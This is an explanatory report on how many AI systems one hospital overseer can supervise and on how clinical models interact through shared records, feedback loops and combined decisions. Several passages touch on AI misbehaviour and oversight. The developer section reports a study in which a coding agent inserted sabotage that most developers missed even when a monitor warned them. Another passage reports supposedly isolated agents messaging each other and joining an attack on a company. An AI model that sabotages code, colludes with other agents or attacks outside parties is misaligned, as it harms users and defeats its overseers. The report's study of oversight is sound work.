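Most of the delay came from people failing to notice that a drone needed help. This delay averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue and 82 seconds dealing with the drone. Some people forgot to fire and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a danger zone. One version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. People who used it became so absorbed in rearranging the upcoming schedule that they lost track of what the drones were currently doing.

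With three people per version, the exact percentages are unreliable, and Cummings and Mitchell advise against generalising from them. They also could not separate the time people spent remembering a drone's situation from the time they spent solving its problem. The size of the noticing delay is still useful to know, because better displays can shorten it. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), five experienced military operators checked the health of simulated drones. At first they compared one drone's figures at a time with a paper list. Each check took 5 minutes, and they could not imagine adding a sixth drone to their five. When the researchers put every drone's figures on one screen and marked the abnormal ones, a check took 2 minutes, and operators spotted most faults within about 5 seconds. They did equally well with ten drones.

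The new display did not help them find the cause of a fault, which had taken 13 minutes on average with the paper list. After further changes, Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones but control the missions and equipment of only three. A hospital should expect a similar gap between the number of dashboards an overseer can scan and the number of faulty systems she can fix.

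### Misjudging how long to leave a machine

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance. They put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently longer than the neglect times in actual use. Videos showed that people saw dead ends coming and redirected the robot early. People also gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it with small obstacles.

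*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can work unaided and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the maximum fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. In the paper's experiment, the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out.

Errors in both directions matter. In the first example, a supervisor who believes that a machine needs her after 25 minutes, when it can be left for 50, returns too often and can handle only 3.5 machines. If she believes she can leave it for 100 minutes, she takes on 11, but each machine then spends 50 minutes of every 110-minute round below the acceptable level, so she has not achieved a fan-out of 11.

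The second error is probably more dangerous with AI systems. A robot stuck against a wall has visibly stopped, but a model whose accuracy has drifted looks the same as before. An overseer can learn the model's true neglect time only by checking its accuracy, so the time between checks limits how soon she can find out that she left it alone too long.

### Why unlike systems take longer

The four drones in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment were alike, so a supervisor who had learned to rescue one could rescue the others. They were also independent, so a mistake with one did not change what another needed. A hospital's AI systems differ from each other, and some exchange data.

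Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into deciding which machine needs attention, recalling its goals and problems, working out what to do, and giving the command. They expect this recall to take longer when the machines are in more varied situations. An overseer who switches from a scan-triage tool to a bed-demand forecast has to recall a different kind of output, group of users and list of known faults before she can start on the problem.

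If this adds 10 minutes to each interaction, and the neglect time is still 50 minutes, fan-out changes as follows.

| Systems | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | 10 minutes | none | 6 |
| Alike | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 4.3 |
| Unlike | 20 minutes | none | 3.5 |
| Unlike | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 |

The extra 10 minutes is an assumption, because none of these experiments measured how long it takes to switch between unlike AI systems. Connections between systems could further reduce the number one person can oversee. For example, if an overseer changes the sepsis alert's threshold, she may need to check the bed-demand forecast sooner because it depends on that alert.

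A hospital can make switching between systems easier by grouping them, either by type or by ward. An overseer responsible for all the scan tools can reuse what she knows about how such models fail, while one responsible for every system on a ward can reuse what she knows about its patients and staff. In radiology, one person could have both advantages. On a general ward with a sepsis alert, a forecast and a letter-drafting tool, the systems have little in common except the ward. Overseers who work there will understand the context better but may need a specialist to diagnose faults in the models.

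### Problems that arrive together

Averages can make supervision look much easier than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots, timed how much help one robot needed with four tasks and estimated the load on an operator with ten robots. In a task with a disk, the robot needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds, so ten robots would keep the operator busy 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent in a task with test tubes. By the simple fan-out formula, one operator could supervise more than 100 robots doing the disk task.

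The paper did not test ten robots running together, and it notes that these averages do not limit waiting times or the number of alerts that arrive at once. If the ten test-tube robots got into trouble at random and independently, then about a quarter of the time that one needed help, at least one of the other nine would need it too. This overlap is harmless if the robot can pause, but a patient's condition can worsen while a sepsis alert waits.

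AI agents can create the same kind of queue by asking questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can ask her or search for the answer itself. Searching may waste effort, but asking a question that the agent could have answered alone may delay one that only the person can answer. In the model, giving an agent more work that it can do without help can lead it to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for the reply. Agents that seem more independent may therefore take up more of the person's attention. This result is mathematical, so a hospital would need to examine its own agents' questions to know whether it applies to them.

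### Missing the failures of steady automation

Fan-out is a calculation about time, but a person with enough time can still stop paying attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people in a flight simulation. In four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the software missed. The share that the software caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

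Among people who had other work to do while monitoring, those using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than those using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability. The poorer detection therefore came from combining constant reliability with other work.

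Most overseers have other work. A nurse who is supposed to notice when the sepsis alert is wrong also has patients to look after. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out a similar conflict for the user of an AI agent, who has to pursue her own goal and judge the agent's steps at the same time. A hospital could give some overseers no other duties while they monitor, but an overseer with ten systems would still have to divide her attention among them.

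A two-hour simulator test can't establish how well a nurse will monitor a system she has used for a year. If anything, it probably overestimates her vigilance, since participants knew that researchers were testing them and complacency still appeared within half an hour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a slower decline at work, in which reviewers who approve by reflex eventually lose the skill to judge the output, and warns that this decline can be under way long before a failure gets through. A year without incidents is therefore weak evidence that an overseer has a manageable number of systems.

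### Developers who supervise several agents

Software developers are among the first people to supervise several AI agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of coding agents at their own organisation, Microsoft. Eight usually ran three sessions at a time, and most ran between two and four. The most anyone normally ran was eight, although one developer had given small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions.

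All 14 people found that keeping track of the sessions took effort. One had forgotten what they had asked an agent to do by the time it finished. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, the events that needed an immediate response. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), people described a similar strain with even one agent. It might finish, stall or ask a question at any moment, so people who did other work while they waited had to keep watching both.

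One person cannot read everything that several agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about 5. Three agents would therefore write roughly 19 to 26 times as fast as their supervisor could read.

Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that planned the work, logged each session and highlighted agents that needed attention. They tested it with 16 developers, who each had 20 minutes to complete six coding tasks with the dashboard and 20 minutes for another six without it.

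| | Without the dashboard | With the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The dashboard did not significantly increase how much control people felt they had or how successful they thought they were at redirecting an agent. The developers did not have to review any code, so the results show how much work they could keep moving but not how many faults they would have caught. A person might be able to keep many more agents busy than she can oversee.

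Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, and 56 percent accepted the malicious code even when a monitor warned them about it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an improved interface for checking an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their judgements meaningfully more accurate.

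A person may be unable to oversee even one agent well if they don't know what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent working on code. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence hardly changed between tasks, though their success at finding defects varied a lot. Having fewer agents to oversee can free some time, but these people also needed to learn which test to run.

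### A survey of workers with several AI tools

The most widely reported number is three. It comes from a January 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time American workers, described in the *Harvard Business Review* article *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026). Several of its authors work for Boston Consulting Group, which ran the survey and advises companies on AI. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that AI tools had increased their overall productivity at work. Isarta's *Brain Fry* gives the average ratings.

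| AI tools used at the same time | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.1 |
| 4 or more | 3.7 |

Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that productivity "plummeted" with four or more tools. That overstates the drop, because people using four or more still gave a higher rating than people using one. The scale also measures agreement, so a worker who is certain of a small gain could give a higher score than one who suspects a large gain.

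The survey compared different people at one time and did not test the effect of giving someone an extra tool. People with four tools may have more complicated jobs, or may have added a fourth because the first three disappointed them. In either case, taking a tool away might not raise their productivity. People may also adopt a second and third tool because they already find AI useful.

The ratings are an even weaker guide to the quality of oversight, because nobody counted the errors that these workers caught or missed. A worker who approves every output from three tools without reading it could feel very productive, and her rating might fall if she began checking the outputs properly. Using a tool oneself is also different from overseeing a system on behalf of a ward full of colleagues.

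In the same survey, workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload, according to Rogelberg. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 percent of AI users had experienced "brain fry", a kind of mental fatigue, and that people with several tools or agents were most at risk. These are also self-reports and associations, but they fit the developers' accounts and give managers a reason to ask overseers about fatigue before giving them another system.

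### Sharing systems between overseers

A hospital could let several people share a group of systems instead of dividing the systems among them. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, compared 16 people who worked alone with 16 pairs in a simulated search for explosives. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had six robots that searched buildings for bombs. The rest also had eight that swept the ground for mines. Partners saw the same screen, could command any robot and sent each other messages.

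With only the bomb robots, people working alone controlled an average of 3.47 robots at a time, and people working in pairs controlled 2.19 each. A pair found about 7.1 bombs, compared with 5 for a person alone. In the harder search, a pair found 30.5 mines and a person alone found 28, so two people found only 9 percent more than one. Whetten and colleagues think the second person could add little because the remaining mines were scattered and hard to find.

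The benefit of working in pairs was spare attention. During the harder search, a simulated commander kept asking questions about the area. Each person in a pair answered 42 percent more of these questions than a person working alone, and felt 27 percent less time pressure. Pairs in which one partner took charge of most of the mine robots also found more mines. Nine of the 16 pairs were married couples, who may cooperate more easily than two hospital employees. Still, spare attention is valuable in oversight, because an overseer without it is unlikely to wonder why a normal-looking figure has stayed the same for a month.

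Porat and colleagues also found that teams generally did better than one operator with the same number of vehicles. But one operator did better for similar tasks and overlapping areas, because a team had to spend time coordinating. On that evidence, a hospital might give three similar scan tools to one person and a more varied set to a team.

Sharing can also shorten queues, as long as the overseers know each other's systems. Suppose two overseers each spend 60 percent of their time on calls about faulty systems, and an average call takes 10 minutes. In a standard queueing model, with calls at random times and of varying lengths, a caller waits 15 minutes on average if each overseer handles only her own systems. If either can take any call, the wait falls to less than 6 minutes. But if each needs 5 extra minutes to read up on her colleague's systems, and half the calls reach the less familiar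 person, the average call takes 12.5 minutes and the wait rises to about 16, slightly longer than without sharing. They could avoid most of this reading by sharing only the systems that both have studied, or by passing a call on only when its usual overseer is away.

High-risk systems need a team in any case, because they run 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40. The hospital would need at least five people to have someone on duty for its sepsis alert at all times, though one of them should still have overall responsibility for it.

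### Finding the limit in one hospital

If each high-risk system in the invented hospital needs 20 hours of review a month, a full-time overseer could in theory oversee eight such systems, or five if reviews should fill no more than 70 percent of her time. This calculation works for reviews she can schedule, but it is of little use for estimating whether she could cope when two wards call at once.

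The hospital could test how many systems one person can oversee instead of relying on the calculation. Olsen and Wood describe a method from robotics in which researchers give a person more and more robots until the total result stops improving. The method requires many trials for each number of robots. For AI oversight, the hospital could have experts plant errors in old cases, then measure how many the overseer finds, and how quickly, with four systems and then with eight.

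A small test would be misleading, because the hospital would need about 60 planted errors at each workload to distinguish reliably between an overseer who catches 90 percent of errors and one who catches 70 percent. At five planted errors a week, the test would take 12 weeks with four systems and another 12 with eight, so the hospital could probably run it only for its high-risk systems. It should not shorten the test by asking overseers how many systems they feel able to manage, because the people in *Looks Fine to Me* felt about equally confident whether or not they were finding the defects.

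## Do systems that work well alone fail together?

Each error in a test of that kind would belong to one system, but a patient can depend on several systems at once. If a patient depends on five systems that are each right in 95 percent of cases, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. Nearly one such patient in four would get at least one wrong output.

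A hospital's AI systems are unlikely to make errors independently, because many of them read the same patient records. Suppose 4 percent of records contain another patient's blood results, and all five systems are wrong about those patients. Each system also makes separate errors on other records, which bring its overall error rate to 5 percent, as before.

| Outputs for one patient | Independent errors | Errors mostly from shared records |
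|---|---|---|
| All five right | 77.4% | 91.1% |
| One or two wrong | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| Three or more wrong | 0.1% | 4.0% |

Both columns have 2,500 errors per 10,000 patients. The faulty records concentrate the errors on fewer people. More patients get five correct outputs, but the number with three or more wrong ones rises from about 12 to 400 per 10,000.

Staff also become less likely to notice a problem. If errors are independent, the other four outputs are correct 81 percent of the time when a sepsis score is wrong, so a doctor may see that something doesn't fit. With the faulty records, all four are wrong too 80 percent of the time. A shared assumption, or one model used for several tasks, can have the same effect, which is partly why bank supervisors care about aggregate risk.

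These sums cover only errors that coincide, but systems can also cause each other's errors. *Integrating enterprise risk management to address AI‐related risks in healthcare* asserts that risks stay contained while algorithms work in isolation, and that problems are more likely once they exchange data. That fairly describes one system feeding another, but systems with no data connection can still affect each other through the patients they share. One system's success can change the records that others learn from, and two systems can prompt staff to take conflicting actions.

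### When one output feeds another

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes hidden dependencies between models. One team's model may write its predictions to a log, and another team may start using them without telling anyone. The paper calls the second team's system an undeclared consumer. When the first team changes its model, it also changes the inputs of a system it may not know exists.

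Even an improvement to one system can do damage this way. Suppose the invented hospital's sepsis alert fires 20 times a day, and the bed-demand forecast has learned to predict one intensive-care admission for every five alerts, so it correctly predicts four a day. Engineers then eliminate ten false alerts a day. The same four patients still need beds, but the forecast now predicts only two admissions. The bed managers would be two beds short each day because of a change that the sepsis team would report as a success.

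One AI system can also pass an error to another through the text it writes. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this by editing old records from 300 hospital admissions. One language model added a diagnosis that did not appear in the record, worded as an open possibility, and a second model then summarised the patient's stay. The main model tested repeated 24.6 percent of the added diagnoses that often occur with the patient's main illness and 16.1 percent of those that rarely do. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5 to 31.2 percent.

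The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and standard quality scores did not change detectably. In a sense the second model worked correctly, because a faithful summary includes what is in the record, but the next doctor may still order tests. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and thought that only 14 of the added diagnoses truly lacked support in the record. Seven of those 14 reappeared, and the clinician rated five of the seven as likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

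Routine AI summaries had a smaller effect. When they made up half the record, the main model's own summary scored 0.43 to 0.47 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than with other added text of the same length. That drop is only about half the normal variation between runs, though a measure of similarity to the doctor's summary fell for all seven models tested. The records date from before hospitals used language models, and the researchers created all the AI text, so the rates in a working hospital could be higher or lower.

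An inventory of connections covers only those that somebody built or noticed. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a cybersecurity evaluation and about 700 had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. However, these were general-purpose agents, not single-task systems.

### When success changes the data

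A model's correct predictions can look wrong once staff act on them. For example, early antibiotics can make a correct sepsis alert look like a false alarm. A model can also make its own predictions come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gives certain transplant patients a 9 percent chance of surviving severe lung failure. The hospital offers a form of life support only to people with at least a 10 percent chance, so these patients go without it and die. When staff retrain the model on the new records, it predicts that no such patients will survive.

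In both cases the model distorts its own data, but other models learn from the same records. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used intensive-care records from New York and Boston to simulate the effect on later models. They released the study before peer review as a preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, and the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published it in 2023 as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*. The records cover 130,000 patients according to the preprint but 130,000 admissions according to the published abstract, which is probably more accurate.

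The researchers set each model's alert threshold to flag 90 percent of the patients who went on to have the outcome. They then measured its specificity, the share of the other patients it correctly did not flag. To simulate a useful model, they assumed that doctors acted on some of its correct warnings and prevented the outcome, and changed those patients' records to match.

They first took a model that predicts death and retrained it on the records it had helped to change. When doctors prevented just 5 percent of the deaths it correctly predicted, its specificity after one retraining was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for a model whose predictions nobody had used. This is 730 false alarms for every 1,000 survivors instead of 560. Part of this loss may come from a further assumption that 1 percent of the patients correctly classified as safe then died of neglect, because such deaths would be very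 hard to predict from the record. The researchers say that retraining did harm even without neglect, and the published abstract reports specificity losses of 9 to 39 percent.

The next simulation is closer to the situation of an organisation that runs many models. In it, a hospital uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and later trains a separate model to predict death. The training records contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. If the kidney model helps doctors prevent some of those injuries, it also prevents some of the deaths.

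| Correctly predicted kidney injuries that doctors prevent | Deaths removed from the training records | Specificity of the new mortality model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.63 |
| 5 percent | 18 | 0.58 |
| 50 percent | 185 | 0.54 |

At the highest of these rates, the new model would raise 460 false alarms for every 1,000 survivors instead of 370. Eighteen deaths is a small change to the records, so chance may explain part of the loss at the lower rate. The largest fall in AUROC was from 0.86 to 0.83, and a hospital that tracked only this measure might not worry. The kidney team would see that its model saves lives, while the mortality team would see a model that was mediocre from the start and have no reason to suspect that the kidney team's model was involved.

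Some of the loss may also come from how performance is measured. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation that kept a published model the same and changed only the patients' outcomes, to imitate successful treatment. The model's scores fell significantly even though it predicted just as well as before. Vaid and colleagues kept the changed outcomes in their records, so their scores may be lower partly because doctors saved some patients. But the changed outcomes also cause a real problem, because a model trained on those records will learn that some danger signs are harmless.

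### When two systems prompt different actions

A sepsis alert may lead a doctor to give a patient fluids on the same morning that a heart-failure tool recommends limiting them. Each could be right for its own condition. The doctor has to notice the conflict and decide, which is harder if one alert went to her and the other to a nurse.

In their last simulation, Vaid and colleagues studied a less visible version of this problem. The kidney and mortality models each make a prediction about the same patient. A doctor acts on one prediction, and the treatment changes the patient's condition. The other prediction was based on the patient's earlier condition, so the simulation marks it as invalid. The researchers calculated effective accuracy, the share of all predictions that were both valid and correct.

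| Share of correct positive predictions acted on | None | 10 percent | 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid kidney-injury predictions | 0 | 118 | 5,841 |
| Invalid mortality predictions | 0 | 141 | 6,962 |
| Effective accuracy, kidney injury | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Effective accuracy, mortality | 0.49 | about 0.49 | 0.35 |

Invalid predictions increased about 49-fold, while the share acted on increased only 7.5-fold. The preprint gives a total of 23,053 predictions, but the falls in accuracy make more sense if each model made that many. The published abstract reports a 1 to 28 percent loss of effective accuracy, which fits these figures.

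Several features of the simulation make the results look worse than a hospital should expect. The run behind these figures included a dummy third model and allowed doctors to act on false alarms, both of which increase the number of invalid predictions. The two real models also had accuracies below 0.5 to begin with, meaning most of their predictions were wrong, because their alert thresholds were set low to catch 90 percent of cases.

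A more serious limitation is that the researchers assumed, rather than measured, that acting on one prediction invalidates the others. If a doctor stops a drug that harms the kidneys, the patient's risk of dying this week may hardly change, and the earlier mortality prediction may still be correct. Effective accuracy would still count it as a failure. If only half of the predictions counted as invalid had become useless, and the rest were as accurate as usual, effective accuracy at the 75 percent rate would be about 0.39 for kidney injury and 0.42 for mortality.

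A hospital could measure this directly. Whenever a doctor acted on a kidney alert, the software would recalculate the patient's mortality score from the next set of results. Staff could then compare the change in score with that in similar untreated patients. If both groups' scores changed by about the same amount, the assumption would be too strong for that pair of models.

Systems can also compete for the same person's time. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) simulates one radiologist using two tools that move urgent scans up the reading list. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which has cleared more than 87 such devices, and they made each simulated tool about as accurate as the average cleared product. One tool looked for a blocked artery in the brain and the other for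 a subdural haemorrhage, a bleed beneath the brain's outer covering. Neither looked for a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed closer to the brain's surface, which the researchers ranked as more urgent than a subdural haemorrhage.

Patients with either of the targeted conditions waited less, on average, than they would have without AI, but patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage waited significantly longer. Reordering the list doesn't make the radiologist read any faster, so moving some patients up moves others down, and here those moved down often had more urgent conditions than those moved up. When the researchers raised the bleed tool's false-positive rate far enough, it mistakenly moved so many subarachnoid bleeds up the list that these patients waited less than they would have without AI.

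Both tools worked as designed, and a study of only the patients they target would have found only benefits. The result still needs to be confirmed in a real radiology department. Mastrianni and colleagues say that data on several tools in one queue are hard to collect, though their earlier software for a single tool matched real-world data. They also assumed that the tools' errors were independent, and the arithmetic at the start of this section is some reason to doubt that.

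### Fair parts and an unfair whole

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that classifiers that are individually fair can form an unfair system when combined. The paper focuses on whether a system treats similar individuals similarly, but extends the results to many fairness tests that compare groups.

To illustrate a group test, suppose a hospital offers home nursing to patients selected by two tools, one that predicts who will return to hospital and one that predicts who will benefit from a nurse's visits. A patient must be selected by both. Each tool selects 50 of the 100 patients considered from each of two districts, so an auditor who checked either tool alone would find equal treatment. But the tools select the same 50 people in the northern district and agree on only 20 in the southern district, so the hospital offers nursing to 50 northern patients and only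 20 southern ones.

| Rule for offering home nursing | Northern district | Southern district |
|---|---|---|
| Either tool used alone | 50 patients | 50 patients |
| Both tools must select the patient | 50 patients | 20 patients |
| One tool is enough | 50 patients | 80 patients |

The rule that combines the tools creates the inequality, and a different rule reverses it. Somebody may have chosen that rule quickly, as office procedure, without thinking of it as part of an AI system.

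Dwork and Ilvento also show that carefully combining seemingly unfair parts can produce a fair whole. If one tool selects 60 northern and 40 southern patients, and the other does the reverse, a hospital could assign each patient to a tool at random and select about 50 from each district. Two patients with the same needs might still get different answers, so the arrangement could pass a test of group fairness but fail one of individual fairness. In either case, an auditor has to check who finally receives the nursing.

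### Recording which predictions staff act on

Vaid and colleagues strongly recommend that hospitals start recording how and when staff act on predictions. Without this record, a hospital cannot tell a failing model from a successful one. Suppose the sepsis alert flags 100 patients each year. Last year, when doctors ignored most alerts, 30 of those patients went into shock, and this year only 15 did. On these totals alone, the alert would seem to have lost half its accuracy. The hospital can see from its record that doctors acted on 60 of this year's alerts, and that 3 of those 60 patients went into shock. Of the 40 patients whom nobody treated early, 12 went into shock, which is still 30 percent. Doctors choose whom to treat, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but the hospital would at least know not to switch the alert off.

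Recording what staff did after each prediction need not take long. If they receive 300 predictions a day that call for action, and each note takes five seconds, the whole hospital spends 25 minutes a day on it. It is harder to establish whether the prediction caused the action, because a doctor who was already leaning towards ordering antibiotics may not know whether the alert affected her decision.

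Vaid and colleagues tried to correct for the models' effect on the data by telling the new model which patients had received treatment because of a prediction and, separately, by leaving those patients out. Neither method fully restored performance, and both barely helped the later mortality model when doctors often acted on predictions. Leaving these patients out also makes serious outcomes even rarer in the training records.

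A more ambitious approach, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention, is to build models that predict what will happen under each treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applies it to the records of 4 million people in Britain and reports risk estimates that stay consistent from one visit to the next. In the best version, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was about 0.1 percentage points. Researchers using this approach must assume they know how treatments, risk factors and outcomes affect each other. That assumption may be reasonable for well-studied treatments, but it is much harder to justify for an intensive care patient receiving ten treatments.

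### Reissuing predictions and using fewer models

Vaid and colleagues also want all relevant predictions reissued whenever a patient's treatment changes. They think issuing predictions in batches every few hours could be harmful, because a doctor may act on one that is already out of date. Reissuing them would take little computing. If 500 inpatients each have three treatment changes a day, and five systems apply to each patient, the hospital would recalculate 7,500 scores a day, far fewer than the 48,000 its sepsis alert already produces.

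*What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, an account from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, says that new predictions should use newly gathered data, which can be expensive or impractical to collect. If a third of those 1,500 daily changes of treatment needed a new blood test, every inpatient would have one extra test a day on average. If the software recalculated without new data, it might give the same score with a later time on it, and the doctor could mistake that for confirmation. The hospital could instead mark the old score as out of date as soon as the treatment changed, then replace it when the next routine results arrived. This would cost little and avoid implying that the software had new information.

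A shorter prediction period would also help, because a forecast of death within 12 hours leaves less time for other treatments to interfere than a forecast of death within three days. But fewer patients die within 12 hours, so developers would have fewer examples to learn from, and doctors would have less warning.

Limiting the number of models per patient reduces both errors and interactions. With three systems instead of five, the chance that all are right rises from 77 to 86 percent, and the number of possible pairs falls from ten to three, but the patient loses whatever the two missing systems would have caught. A simple cap can also block a tool that would correct another's side effects. In Mastrianni and colleagues' simulations, patients with a subdural haemorrhage waited longer with only the blocked-artery tool in use than they would have without AI. Adding the second tool made their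 wait shorter than it would have been without AI and made little difference to patients with blocked arteries.

### Testing systems together

A cap on the number of systems works best once a hospital knows which ones interfere with each other, and to learn that it has to test them together. It could start by running every system on the same past patients' records, in the order that events happened. Staff would count the patients with three or more wrong outputs, and those for whom two systems recommended incompatible treatments. They could then blank out the laboratory feed in the test copy to see which systems went wrong, or change the sepsis threshold to see the effect on the bed-demand forecast.

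Joint failures are rarer than single ones, so these tests need more cases. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one patient in 1,000 gets three or more wrong outputs, the hospital would need to check about 3,000 patients and find no such failure. It would also have to repeat the relevant part of the test when a model changes. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the Vaid study's advice that developers simulate each model's updating strategy at every site that will use it.

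Mastrianni and colleagues have made their simulation software for triage tools freely available. Before buying anything, a radiology department can enter its own mix of conditions, reading times and tools to see which patients would wait longer. The department has to include conditions that no tool targets, because patients with those conditions bear most of the delay.

Old records and simulations can't show how doctors and nurses will respond to several systems at once. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* points out that comparing results before and after a launch cannot separate the model's effect from changes already under way. Hospitals can avoid this problem by choosing at random which wards get a system. Preliminary results from one such trial, not yet peer reviewed, suggest that an early-warning system based on nurses' records reduced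 deaths by 35.6 percent.

That trial tested one system. To test whether two systems interfere with each other, a hospital group would need four sets of wards: one with neither system, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. Testing every combination of five systems would take 32 sets, more than the number of wards in most hospitals, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that even an ordinary trial can take several years. A hospital group could therefore run such a trial for only one or two pairs, and the best candidates are high-risk systems that apply to the same patients and call for different treatments.
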